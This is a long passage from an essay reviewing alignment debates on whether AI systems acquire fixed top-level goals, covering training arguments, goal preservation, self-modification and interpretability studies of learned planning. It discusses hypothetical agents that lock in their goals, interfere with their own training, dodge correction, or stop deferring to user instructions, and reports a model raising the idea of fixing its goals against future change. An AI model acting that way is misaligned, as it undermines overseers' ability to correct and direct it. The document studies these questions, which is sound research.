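Next they imagine a chef whose top-level goal is the long-term success of a restaurant. A customer orders a chocolate cake. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so while baking the cake she should avoid wasting ingredients or damaging tools that she might need for other dishes. She should also put the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Nearly every task in the kitchen requires clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who cared only about this cake might grab as much of these as she could, but one who bakes it for the restaurant's sake has reason to leave them available, and even to wipe down a counter for someone else.

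From here the argument goes as follows:

1. A subgoal that serves a larger goal comes with constraints against spoiling other subgoals.
2. Many different larger goals would produce roughly the same constraints, because they depend on the same few resources.
3. A mind could therefore follow these constraints without knowing which larger goal they serve.
4. A general-purpose mind has to be able to handle subgoals anyway, so it might not need a different kind of goal at the top.

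The safety of such a mind is a separate question from whether the constraints could do a wrapper's work.

One commenter pointed out that the chefs are considerate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Any two agents who know they share an end have reason to coordinate and make their actions easy to follow, whether or not their goals are instrumental. The commenter also noticed that the story has no restaurant owner. An owner would naturally steer the chefs toward the restaurant's success, so anyone who removes the owner should explain what happens instead. The commenter predicted that an agent with no terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything.

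Wentworth and Lorell replied that this misreads a claim about subgoals as a claim about agents. Each subgoal is an optimisation problem with constraints, and they hope that roughly the same constraints will appear whatever the top-level goal is. If converting the universe into robots would interfere with the subgoals of many different goals, the constraints rule it out. They accept that some robots might be built on a large scale, but only where this didn't get in the way, and other plans could use the robots.

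The commenter distinguished two ways to protect a larger plan. One is to check each action against the final goal, which a system without a final goal can't do. The other is to restrict every subgoal to local, reversible changes. This needs no final goal, and it takes less work when many subgoals are running at once because the system doesn't have to check every combination of actions. Wentworth and Lorell agreed with this reading. The commenter still expected checking to be more common in simple situations, and thought that constraints are usually either easy to get around or so strict that nothing gets done.

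Another comment described a head chef who closes the kitchen for a month to add seats and better ovens. The closure stops the other chefs from doing their jobs, but it may be the best thing for the restaurant. A rule against obstructing other chefs would forbid it, while checking it against the restaurant's long-term success would allow it.

### Limits and targets

The reply about robots works only if the constraints are limits rather than targets. Suppose we measure how much a chef gets in the way by counting how many of 100 possible orders the kitchen could still fill. A limit might require the count to stay at 90 or above. A target would require the chef to get the count as high as possible, so she would buy more plates, more ovens and eventually the shop next door. A permanent target like this is a top-level goal again, because it ranks every outcome on a single scale, and it leads more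 or less to the batteries and robots that the commenter predicted. A limit of 90 doesn't rank the outcomes it allows. Wentworth and Lorell's chef seems to follow both kinds of rule to some extent, because she avoids using up counter space and also creates more of it for others.

To set a limit, we need a list of orders to count. In the restaurant that list is the menu, which exists because somebody wanted to run a restaurant. Another commenter observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches, so the claim that most goals produce similar constraints depends on which goals we include. Johnswentworth's earlier argument about heuristics gives the claim some support, since scarce time and money affect nearly every project. But a chef can know that everyone is short of counter space without knowing how much of it to leave free.

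Some subgoals will conflict whatever the constraints are. If there is one egg left and one customer wants an omelette while another wants a cake, something has to decide between them. Comparing how useful the egg is for each dish is difficult because usefulness is hard to add up when nothing is valuable for its own sake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* warns that a sum of instrumental values may count the same value twice. For example, the flour that goes into a cake and the money that buys the flour are both valuable because of the same cake. Other subgoals are opposed from the start, like those of a police officer and a burglar, and one participant in the discussion thought the whole argument failed for law enforcement and war.

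Nobody has yet shown that the constraints converge, and Wentworth and Lorell list this as work to do. They propose taking a class of optimisation problems, splitting them into subproblems, writing out the constraints on each one and looking for patterns. They also suggest training an AI to work alongside many copies of itself, to see whether it learns goals of this kind. One commenter had informally tried something similar by repeatedly splitting their own goals into smaller ones, but didn't find pieces that looked independent of the original goal. The commenter later decided that these examples weren't much evidence either way.

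Even a perfect set of constraints wouldn't make an agent act, because a chef can obey a rule against breaking plates by standing still all day. One commenter drew goals as points with arrows to the goals they serve, and concluded that an agent with no terminal goals would need arrows that run in a circle, so that it does A in order to do B and B in order to do A. If nothing could interrupt that circle, keeping it going would in effect be a fixed top-level goal. But a goal can also serve a request from outside the agent. A chef bakes a cake because a customer ordered one, and the goal may change with the next order.

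## Would training or self-modification add a fixed top-level goal anyway?

A planner can work without a goal-directed wrapper and still end up inside one. Several people who replied to nostalgebraist roughly accepted that planning and reasoning don't need a wrapper to work, but argued that capable systems end up with one anyway. They usually argued that training would add it or that systems would add it by modifying themselves.

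### Does training favour search?

John Wentworth expects training to produce general-purpose search because it is compact. A system that has to solve many kinds of problem could store a separate routine for each, or it could store one search procedure, one world model and some methods for generating heuristics, and take each problem as a goal. Suppose each separate routine takes 50 units of storage, the shared machinery takes 2,000, and each goal specification takes 1. For ten kinds of problem, the separate routines need 500 units and the shared system needs 2,010. For a thousand kinds, the separate routines need 50,000 and the shared system needs 3,000. If training favours compact solutions, it should favour the shared system once the problems are varied enough.

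This argument supports a retargetable tool. The search saves space because its goal can change from one call to the next, and nothing in the calculation requires a permanent goal above it. A related argument, however, leads to a fixed goal. A search procedure with one simple objective is a very short program that produces complicated behaviour, so a process that looks for short programs might find one with its own objective.

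Ivan Vendrov, another writer on AI alignment, objected that gradient descent does not select for inner search. Engineers choose a network's number of parameters before training it, so a solution gains little from being compact. The computation available for each output is also fixed, and search uses a lot of it. With four options at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten steps. A large network can store many good responses but has little computation for comparing candidates, so Vendrov expects training to favour stored responses.

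The chess networks partly support both sides. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached grandmaster level in fast games without any external search. But Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's policy network looks ahead internally, so gradient descent can produce a limited form of search even when computation is tight. Vendrov's objection is also weaker for language models that reason in text, since they can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more. Both sides are arguing about whether training produces a search procedure, which leaves open what would supply the goals.

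### The argument from diverse environments

Thane Ruthenis argued for the missing step in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. He considers an agent that some process improves through small local changes, as gradient descent and natural selection do. The process scores the agent's behaviour with a reward function, R. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Each change raises the agent's score on R, so training moves towards agents that need less and less correction.
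2. In a few familiar environments, an agent can score well using rules of thumb or a collection of values that apply in different contexts. It doesn't need to represent R.
3. If the environments are diverse enough, and some are entirely new to the agent, any such substitute for R will lead it astray in at least one of them.
4. Only an agent that represents R and aims at it will do well in all of them, so training will produce one.
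5. In some environments, resources are so scarce that pursuing anything else lowers the score. Training will therefore remove every other goal and leave an agent that pursues only R, as hard as it can.

One of Ruthenis's examples is an agent that learns to win boat races. If all the races take place on similar courses, a habit of steering towards buoys might be enough. He then imagines races in space, races with realistic controls, and contests in which the agent has to design the fastest boat or train the best pilot. Steering towards buoys is useless in a design contest, and the successful behaviours across all these contests have only winning in common.

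Ruthenis concedes that explicit pursuit of a goal is slow and that good heuristics often do as well, which is why a calculator doesn't need a goal to add. He says that intelligent minds in general need not tend towards wrappers, and that the tendency comes from how every known process for producing intelligence works. He also thinks the shift towards a wrapper could stop halfway, as he believes it did in humans.

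### What a training score can't distinguish

The commenter who argued with Ruthenis at greatest length pointed out that the post conflates two questions. The first is whether the agent's structure is a wrapper-mind, a set of reflexes, a bundle of competing values or something else. The second is whether the agent pursues R, something that usually goes along with R, or something unrelated.

A high training score doesn't show what an agent values or whether it is a wrapper-mind, with one fixed top-level goal. Suppose a wrapper-mind wants to maximise paperclips and has worked out that it should win boat races while it is in training. It will earn the same score as an agent that cares about winning, so the score doesn't lead gradient descent to favour either one. Similarly, a wrapper-mind and an agent with a bundle of values will receive the same rewards if they take the same actions in every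 race, even though they might behave very differently after training.

Ruthenis answered that behaviour can still be evidence about structure, because only certain internal arrangements could keep an agent aimed at R across so many environments. That may be true, but it requires a separate argument that other arrangements couldn't keep the agent aimed at R, or that gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

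The same commenter suspected that the argument was circular. He could easily imagine a training run producing a highly competent agent that did not pursue R, and he expected the reply that the environments had not been diverse enough. In that case, "diverse enough" just means "diverse enough to produce an agent that pursues R", and the argument yields no predictions. Ruthenis at first accepted this description and defended it as an idealisation that real training approximates, as real surfaces approximate frictionless ones. When the commenter asked why that was the relevant ideal, Ruthenis said it might not have been the right frame and offered a different argument.

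The first step also has a more concrete problem. An agent can need little correction because it scores well everywhere, or because it avoids the situations in which training would correct it. For example, an agent might face a fork in a road where the left path is worth 10 points on average and the right path is worth 2. On its first trip, it goes left, has bad luck and scores −5. On its second, it goes right and scores 2. From then on it always goes right and gets the 2 points it expects, so its estimates never change, even though the left path has a higher average score under R.

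Other participants gave similar cases. In one, R gives a large reward for taking drugs, but an agent that always refuses to try them never receives the reward, so training never makes it a drug user. In another, engineers take a program that already plays chess well and start rewarding it only for marching its king unprotected towards the enemy pawns. Because the program has learned to keep its king safe, it never makes the rewarded move, so the new reward has nothing to reinforce.

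More environments don't solve this problem if the agent decides what to try in each one. Ruthenis's conclusion would also depend on a guarantee that the agent explores every rewarding course of action often enough. The participant who gave the drugs example thought this was a far stronger condition than having diverse environments, and was fairly confident that nobody would meet it with a realistic AGI. Ruthenis replied that imperfect exploration is another way real training falls short of the ideal, and that better training would come closer to producing his R-maximiser.

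Another commenter noted that a collection of contextual values that wins every race in the training set would receive no corrections from training, just like an R-maximiser. Even if training would leave some ideal R-maximiser unchanged, it doesn't follow that training moves the agent towards one from where it starts. Real training also stops long before it reaches a point where it would no longer change the agent. One participant observed that driving a language model's error close to its minimum on the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would be extremely expensive.

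### A tool for making new heuristics

The second argument in the discussion of *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* starts from limited memory. If an environment is too complicated for an agent to store every heuristic it will need, the agent has to produce new ones as it goes, so training must build a generator of heuristics. Ruthenis argued that this generator would have to rank above the heuristics, so that it could suppress or rewrite any that stopped serving R, and that training would keep pointing it towards R.

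His critic agreed that a capable agent needs a generator of this kind but saw no reason for it to control the agent. The agent's contextual values could instead call the generator as a temporary subroutine. In an unfamiliar situation, the active values would give it a subgoal, store the heuristics it returned, and go on guiding the agent as before. The route planner A* already works this way, since it takes its goal from whatever calls it. The critic added that always focusing on the final goal could even get in the way. For example, once an agent trying to win a boat race has worked out that it needs a fast boat, thinking about winning won't help it design the hull.

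Ruthenis accepted that the generator would be general and could work on subgoals like boat design, but he argued that training would shape what the agent used it for. Suppose an agent gets a reward only at the end of each race it wins, but has also come to like driving in elegant circles. In one race, it asks the generator for ways to go faster and wins, so training strengthens both the generator and the tendency to use it for speed. In the next, it loses because it asks for ways to make better circles, and training strengthens neither the generator nor the tendency to use it for circles. After many races, the agent could have an excellent general-purpose generator that it only ever uses to win.

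This is a better argument than the first, because it doesn't assume that the generator has any goal of its own. It does assume that the reward at the end of the race is the only thing that changes the agent. Many reinforcement learning systems also learn between rewards. They use a quantity called the temporal-difference error, which in its simplest form is

error = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward for the latest step, V(s) is the agent's estimate of future reward before the step, and V(s′) is its estimate afterwards. If the boat takes a corner well and the estimate rises from 4 to 6, the error is 2 even though r is zero, and the system reinforces the way the boat took the corner.

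The critic thought that any training that could produce an AGI would have to include learning of this sort, because an agent that learned only from rare final successes would learn far too slowly. He compared this learning to a baby reaching for a bottle, missing, and adjusting the next reach. An agent that learns this way can get better at what it is trying to do, whether or not R rewards it.

This may not free the agent from R, however. In the boat example, V forecasts future reward, so the standard the agent learns from between rewards also comes from R. An inaccurate forecast could reinforce circling for a while, but if the agent keeps circling and losing, the forecast should fall. The agent would be more independent of R if it could learn within a single race using its memory, without any change to its parameters. Ruthenis identified this as a crux. He thought an agent would need to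 be quite advanced before it could systematically improve by its own standards, but said he would have to revise his views significantly toward shard theory if models can learn to do this early on.

He also admitted that when he wrote the post he had not considered training that updates the agent between rewards. He was undecided about whether the generator would be a fixed wrapper or emerge from a collection of values, and he expected something more convoluted than either. He still maintained that agents develop structures that direct them, in any environment, towards something closely correlated with the intended goal. He had never claimed that training would instil exactly that goal, and he thought a sufficiently advanced agent would probably start to interfere with its own training before that happened.

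That conclusion falls well short of Fixity. Ruthenis and his critic discussed the example of an agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win at one it has never seen. Ruthenis took this to suggest that the agent has some general representation of winning, which it uses to work out a goal for each new game. The critic replied that winning means something different in every game. An agent might recognise that players in red and blue are carrying guns, recall that shooting the other team led to reward in similar games, and try that first. It would then have a different goal in each game and no permanent goal above them.

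Both accounts fit an agent that wins, but the critic suggested a way to tell them apart, using animals. Food, mates and safety all tend to help an animal reproduce. Suppose an animal learns that it can make thousands of copies of itself. It should change its behaviour at once if reproduction is its top-level goal, but it will go on as before if it cares separately about food, mates and safety.

### Alice and the werewolf

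Even if training leaves an agent with shifting goals, the agent might later fix them in place itself. The usual argument is that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it, but nostalgebraist objected that such an agent already has a wrapper. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the process can start without one. On his account, goals begin unstable and become more stable because stable optimisation steers the future more effectively. An agent with shifting goals can always see that some stable goal would be an improvement, although its view of which goal to stabilise will change over time.

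Bensinger's example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at each full moon. She turns a switch on as a human and off as a werewolf. To put numbers on this, suppose Alice has 100 units of resources and each reversal uses up 5. After ten reversals, she has 50 left. If her two sides agree on a compromise before the first reversal and modify themselves to keep to it, they still have all 100. With an equal split, each side gets 50 units to use as it wants, compared with 25 after the struggle. Any agreement that takes fewer than 50 units to set up would leave them better off overall.

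The compromise would give Alice a single goal that both sides had agreed never to change, so she would become an agent with a wrapper. Bensinger also mentions that the same result could come about without a compromise, if human Alice grows strong enough to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or brainwash her other side.

Alice needs a particular kind of preference for this to work. Let V be the values she holds now, as a human, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the state of the world in each successive phase. If she judges every phase by her present values, she wants to maximise

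V(s₁) + V(s₂) + V(s₃) + …

The werewolf is in control during the second phase, but V(s₂) is part of the sum, so human Alice cares about the switch that night and has a reason to influence it. Suppose instead that she and the werewolf each care only about the current phase, so that her total in the first phase is just V(s₁). If having the switch on for that phase is worth 8 units to her, she will give up 5 to turn it on. But she won't give up even one unit to save 50 in later phases. The werewolf will reason the same way, so they will waste half their resources and neither will ever have a reason to stop.

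So changing goals create pressure for a fixed goal only when each goal also concerns what happens after it has been replaced. People's goals seem to do this only in part. Someone who saves for retirement cares what happens to her at seventy, but she may be content to let her seventy-year-old self decide what to do with the money.

The two sides also need a way to enforce the agreement, and each has to prefer it to fighting. If Alice, a human, thinks she has a 60% chance of taking control and keeping 90 units for herself, fighting is worth 54 units to her on average, which is more than her half of the compromise. An agent at this point may still end up with a fixed goal, but it will be the winning side's goal.

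### What if the target is wrong?

Critics of the wrapper picture also reply that an optimiser with nothing to check it will over-optimise a flawed target. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks something well under ordinary conditions stops tracking it when someone optimises hard for the measure. Alice might agree to measure her well-being by hours spent outdoors, which works until she starts sleeping rough to add hours. If she has made the agreement unchangeable, she can't correct the measure.

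Greater ability makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent chooses among 20 equally good options, and its estimates of their value have a typical error of 1 point. On average, the option that looks best will look about 1.9 points better than it is. With 10,000 options, it will look about 3.9 points better. A more powerful search finds more good options, but it also finds more options that its standard wrongly rates highly. An agent that knows this has a reason to keep its standard open to revision, but it must weigh that reason against the resources that Alice's compromise would save.

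Over-optimisation is a good reason not to lock in a crude goal, but a weaker reason to avoid locking in any goal at all, because an agent with a fixed goal can reduce the risk in at least two ways. It can allow for its own errors by ranking options on a cautious estimate, such as a value it is 95% sure the option will exceed, and by demanding more certainty when it compares more options. It can also have a fixed goal that requires it to keep learning, as does Darcey's machine, which makes whatever people mean by "paperclip". Both agents would still have wrappers in nostalgebraist's sense.

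### Money pumps

Money pumps could also lead to a fixed goal. These are trades that exploit circular preferences, like the fruit swaps in the first section. After a hundred rounds of those swaps, the trader has the same banana and 300 fewer pennies. She is worse off by her own standards, even though she made every trade willingly.

Similar arguments cover choices that involve risk. Together, they support the conditions under which an agent acts as if it had a utility function. One such condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Philosophers disagree about several of the conditions, but even if all of them are right, they govern how an agent's preferences at a given time relate to each other and don't rule out different preferences later.

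An agent whose preferences change over time can also lose money in a way that resembles a money pump. Suppose Bea starts the week with a cherry. On Monday she prefers apples, so she pays a penny to swap it for an apple. By Friday she prefers cherries, so she pays another penny to swap back, which leaves her with a cherry and two fewer pennies.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what Bea got in between. Someone who pays to exchange her bicycle for skis every winter, and pays again every spring to reverse the exchange, ends each year with the same bicycle and less money, but she has had a winter of skiing. If Bea got nothing from having the apple during the week, the trades were a waste. A fixed goal would protect her from this kind of loss, but she could also have avoided it on Monday by predicting that she would want to swap back, without changing what she wanted on either day.

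TekhneMakre, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, gave a more careful version of the coherence argument. An agent can have large effects on the world only if its actions add up in a consistent direction. A crew that builds a bridge one week and dismantles it the next will never finish. On this argument, the larger an agent's effects, the closer its behaviour is to maximising some utility function.

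This is plausible, and because it is a matter of degree, it doesn't require unrealistically perfect consistency. But it only requires a goal to last as long as the project. The crew can finish the bridge and then decide, for unrelated reasons, to take up farming. A thousand-year project would need either a goal that lasts that long or a series of people who each choose to continue it.

TekhneMakre also discussed reflective stability, the property of a mind that would not choose to change how it makes decisions. The worry is that a mind whose behaviour doesn't fit any single goal will lack this property and will rewrite itself until its behaviour does fit one. TekhneMakre said that this was very much not a theorem and hoped it was false, and mentioned satisficers, agents that accept any plan that scores above some threshold, as a possible exception. Suppose a satisficer's threshold is 90,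 and it expects to score 92 if it stays as it is and 99 if it turns itself into a maximiser. Both scores are above the threshold, so it could remain a satisficer, but nothing in its decision rule stops it from becoming a maximiser.

Theorists have a practical reason to concentrate on minds with stable goals, even if real minds might not have them. TekhneMakre pointed out that if a mind may rewrite its own decision-making at any time, anything a theorist proves about the present version may fail for the next. This is a good reason to study stable minds, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will become stable.

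### Why a mind might admit new values

Quintin Pope questioned the assumption that an agent has a definite list of goals to stabilise. He thinks learning systems have something closer to a continuous distribution over possible values. Which values are active depends heavily on the situation, and the distribution changes as the system encounters new situations.

In Pope's account, an agent's existing values can give it reasons to adopt a new one. His example is a person with ordinary moral values, such as not stealing and being kind, who must choose a charity. Those values were formed in everyday life and give little guidance about comparing charities, so the person considers adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Utilitarianism answers the question about charities, but it also has implications for stealing and kindness,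 where the person's existing values already give clear answers.

Pope describes what follows as a negotiation. The person looks for cases where utilitarianism conflicts with their older values, and for each one modifies the new value, limits the situations in which it applies, or gives it up. The result might be a rule-based utilitarianism that rarely recommends stealing. Pope believes that people do this when they do moral philosophy, and that most systems capable of acquiring values would do something similar.

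Pope agrees with part of Bensinger's argument. He thinks that if an agent's competing values were intelligent enough, they would settle on a joint policy that couldn't serve one value better without serving another worse. The whole agent would then, in his view, act as if it had a utility function. But in his account the settlement doesn't have to be final. An agent might give kindness a weight of 0.6 and honesty 0.4, and after meeting a new kind of problem, give kindness 0.5, honesty 0.3 and some new value 0.2. Each set of weights defines a consistent goal, but the agent's goal has changed.

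How long this continues depends on how often the agent meets situations its values can't handle. An agent that had explored most of what it would ever face might no longer need new values. An agent could also foresee the negotiations and try to settle them all at once, but then it would be choosing between values for situations it did not yet understand.

### A problem of timing

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) challenge the claim that an agent with a clear top-level goal has an instrumental reason to keep it. That claim is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made influential. The thesis holds that certain subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect a superintelligence to adopt them whatever that goal is. Preserving its own goals is supposed to be one of these subgoals.

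Southan, Ward and Semler object that an agent that gives up its goal does not act irrationally at any moment. They call this the timing problem. Instrumental rationality tells agents to take the means to the goals they have. Suppose an AI wants paperclips on Monday and no longer wants them on Tuesday. It acts rationally when it makes paperclips on Monday, and it does not act irrationally when it makes none on Tuesday, because it no longer has a goal that requires any.

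In the standard example on the other side, Gandhi is offered a pill that would turn him into a murderer, and he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. When he decides, he still has the goal that the pill would remove, and he can foresee the deaths. Refusing seems to be an ordinary means to a goal he already has. The timing problem is more convincing for goals that lapse without any decision than for goals that an agent would have to choose to abandon.

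In an online discussion of the paper, a critic drew a related distinction between two kinds of agent. The first judges every future state by its current values, as Alice does when she worries about the werewolf, so it will usually try to prevent any change in its values that it foresees. The second judges each future state by the values it will have at that time. The critic found this second kind very strange because it would want to give itself easily satisfied goals as soon as it could, such as valuing only the existence of rocks. He also said that, as far as he knew, no one had yet given a satisfying description of an agent that is simply indifferent to changes in its goals.

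The critic thought AIs would probably be of the first kind, since humans are roughly like that, current AIs seem to be a little like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. A defender of the paper replied that this might well be true, but that it isn't an argument from instrumental rationality, because it adds an assumption about what the agent cares about. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for almost any superintelligence, including one quite unlike humans or current AIs. An argument that relies on resemblance to humans and current AIs can't support that conclusion, although it may be enough for the systems companies are likely to build.

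## Do current AI systems work as tools for any goal?

Most AI systems that companies are building now are large language models. The A* route planner takes its goal as a separate input, whereas a language model takes a single stretch of text with the goal somewhere in it. How well the model can serve different goals depends on how reliably it identifies the goal in the text, and on what else its training has led it to do.

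### How a prompt supplies a goal

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

To generate text, software picks the next token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text a user or developer supplies at the start.

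Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the internet, books and other sources. At this stage, the model may continue the prompt "Write a short poem about a bridge" with a poem or with the next exercise on a school worksheet, because the request is only evidence about what kind of document it comes from.

Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests followed by good responses, so that it normally tries to fulfil requests. Developers usually also reward responses that people or other models judge to be helpful, honest and harmless. This gives the model some standing tendencies that no user asked for, such as refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent.

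Reinforcement learning makes the model better at long tasks. The model gets a problem with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training reinforces the reasoning and actions that led to success. The model learns to divide a problem into parts, detect its mistakes and return to the original request after finishing a part. Because the tasks vary, it learns to do this for many goals.

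A prompt usually mixes together the inputs to the planning function Plan(M, s, G): the goal, the starting state and some facts about the world. A model can therefore treat part of the situation as part of the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. The researchers gave the model text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

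In another set of mazes, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in identical mazes without a key (71% against 76%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt did not fully suppress this association. A* would have ignored the key, because it doesn't affect the distance to the goal.

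### Does a predictor want anything?

Some writers on alignment describe models trained only to predict as "goal-agnostic". On this view, such a model has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input, and any goal in its output comes from the input text. If the prompt is the first half of a chess game between strong players, the model predicts strong moves, but it has no preference for playing chess.

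The main argument for this view is that a preference that improves predictions in one context will usually damage them in another. Suppose a model learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. In some antichess position, players give up their queen 80% of the time. Training penalizes the model by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to what came next. If it predicts 80%, its average penalty is 0.50. If a preference for keeping the queen carries over from ordinary chess and the model predicts 60%, the average penalty rises to 0.59, so training will weaken the preference's influence on antichess predictions. A few shared preferences might survive if the model had only two games to predict, but it is hard to think of a preference about the world that would also help it predict novels, computer programs, arguments and laboratory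 records.

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering text toward words that are easier to predict. The text already exists, so if the model overestimates the probability of a dull word, its current prediction gets worse and the words that follow stay the same.

This argument applies to the model but not to every system people can create by prompting it. A thermostat has no target temperature until someone sets one. Similarly, a model with the standing instruction "make this account as profitable as possible" may be part of a system with a goal, even if the model alone has none. Defenders of goal agnosticism accept this and see the model as a base on which people can build agents with goals. Their definition also requires that a dangerous agent be extremely unlikely to appear unless someone asks for one.

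The argument is also weaker after pretraining. Pretraining penalizes a model's errors on every word, so the model has little room to develop preferences that don't help it predict. It has much more room when the reward comes at the end of a long task, because many different internal arrangements could have led to that reward.

Strictly speaking, today's chat assistants are not goal-agnostic. A model that refuses to help make a nerve agent, however the user phrases the request, has at least one preference that holds across prompts. Current assistants therefore work as tools for many goals, but not all. This does not make them wrapper-minds, because refusals limit their answers rather than give them a goal to pursue.

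### Would a better reasoner question its instructions?

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) that a sufficiently capable model may stop taking its goals from the prompt. He imagines a future assistant, SuperClaude, that is good at long tasks and behaves very well. When a user asks it to evaluate a product, it first sorts the reviews into real and fake. After sorting them, it asks itself why it did that and recalls that the sorting was for the evaluation. After finishing the evaluation, it asks the same question and recalls that a user requested it.

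At this point the model could hand over the results, and Herd expects that it usually would. But it could also check why it follows users' requests. Its training has taught it to check what a subgoal is for, because a system that misunderstands a subgoal's purpose may do useless work. Only a label distinguishes the user's request from the other steps in the chain, and Herd thinks it unwise to assume that the model will always stop checking when it reaches that label.

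He lists several conclusions it might reach. It might decide that its goal really is to follow instructions or to be helpful. It might instead notice that what it calls instructions are just earlier entries in its input, and that it can write such entries itself. It might also find that its habits imply many values in different contexts, and try to combine them into one.

Herd considers whether training on tasks would prevent this. A model that switches goals halfway through a task will usually fail it, so training discourages switching. But the pressure fades as switching becomes rarer, so the tendency ends up only about as weak as training required. Suppose a model abandons one in every 100,000 tasks during training. Training will rarely have a case to correct, but if people then give the model ten million tasks, it will abandon about 100 of them at the same rate. Developers also can't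 train the model never to think about goals, because it needs to think about subgoals and about what users mean.

Herd describes how an agent could acquire a fixed goal without starting with one. He suggests that an agent with several open-ended goals will eventually notice that they compete for its time and that its future self might drop some of them. It would then have a reason to decide which goals matter most and to stop its future self from changing the order. He compares this to a liquid becoming solid. The argument resembles Rob Bensinger's story about Alice and the werewolf, and both assume that the agent cares now about what happens after its goals change.

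The first step is also open to doubt. A person who wonders why they get thirsty, or even wishes they didn't, will still get thirsty. Similarly, a model might question its tendency to follow instructions and still keep it, especially since developers have trained it so heavily to follow them. And if the model looks for a further goal behind the user's request and finds none, the chain of reasons may end with the request.

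There is little evidence. As of September 2025, Herd had found no study that directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their goals. The closest, from 2024, tested whether models of the GPT-4 generation could move sensibly from subgoals up to the goals they served. His own test was a single session in which Claude Opus 4.1, unprompted, raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals. This shows that a current model can produce the idea, but language models can produce almost any idea that people have written down, and this one is common in writing about AI.

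### Can anyone change the goal inside a network?

Researchers can test whether a network's goal is separable from its planner by altering the network's internal activity while it runs to try to change the goal. A weaker method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from that activity. *Searching for Search* warns that probes can mislead. For instance, a probe that seems to detect AlphaZero's evaluation of king safety may only be detecting how many pieces are left on the board.

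*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner et al., 2023) studied a small network trained to move a mouse through mazes to reach cheese. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, and when later tests put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead. The paper identified eleven channels in the middle of the network whose activity tracked the cheese's position. Editing this activity could often send the mouse to a chosen place, though it worked less well for places far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. The edits did not remove the mouse's tendency to head for the corner, so only the goal of reaching the cheese was shown to be partly separable from the rest of the network.

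*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, yet the researchers could read planned routes for the player and each box from its activity. These plans grew step by step before the network moved, forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the network often followed it. The study is good evidence of learned planning. But the researchers did not try to change the goal of the plans, so the study leaves open whether the planning can be separated from the goal of getting boxes onto marked squares.

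Language models plan ahead too. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, it already had internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme.

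This experiment is a small case of retargeting. The model had set the target word as a subgoal, and when the edit replaced that word, the process that builds a line towards its last word worked with the new one. But the edit did not change the goal of completing the poem or the tendency to do what the prompt asks, so the experiment shows only that the subgoal was separable from the process that pursued it.

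Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for the goal square in their maze-walking model. Before the model reasoned about its move, a probe could correctly identify about three-quarters of the squares on the map as walls, open squares, the goal and so on. Its estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest maps. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% would have been right in the maze the probe recovered. Another probe could predict the model's next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterward. Before reasoning, it could also predict the next five moves in order about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

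The attempt to change the goal was less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a map on which the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model chose a different move only when they did this in every layer at once, and only in the part of the input that described the map or just before the model answered. They call these experiments preliminary. Information about the goal seems to be spread through the network, whereas A* receives the goal as a single set of coordinates. Users can easily give the model a new goal by changing the prompt, but nobody has shown how to do it by changing one part of the network.

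None of these studies found a goal-directed wrapper, but their methods are too weak to rule one out. Thane Ruthenis, who defended wrapper-minds against nostalgebraist, agrees that language models do not contain a hidden planner with its own agenda. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he takes this as evidence that language models are the wrong kind of system to become AGI, and leaves his expectations about AGI unchanged. That position is consistent, but if language models become able to do nearly everything people can do and still show no sign of a wrapper, it will be hard to keep treating them as irrelevant.

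### How fully do models pursue the goal in the prompt?

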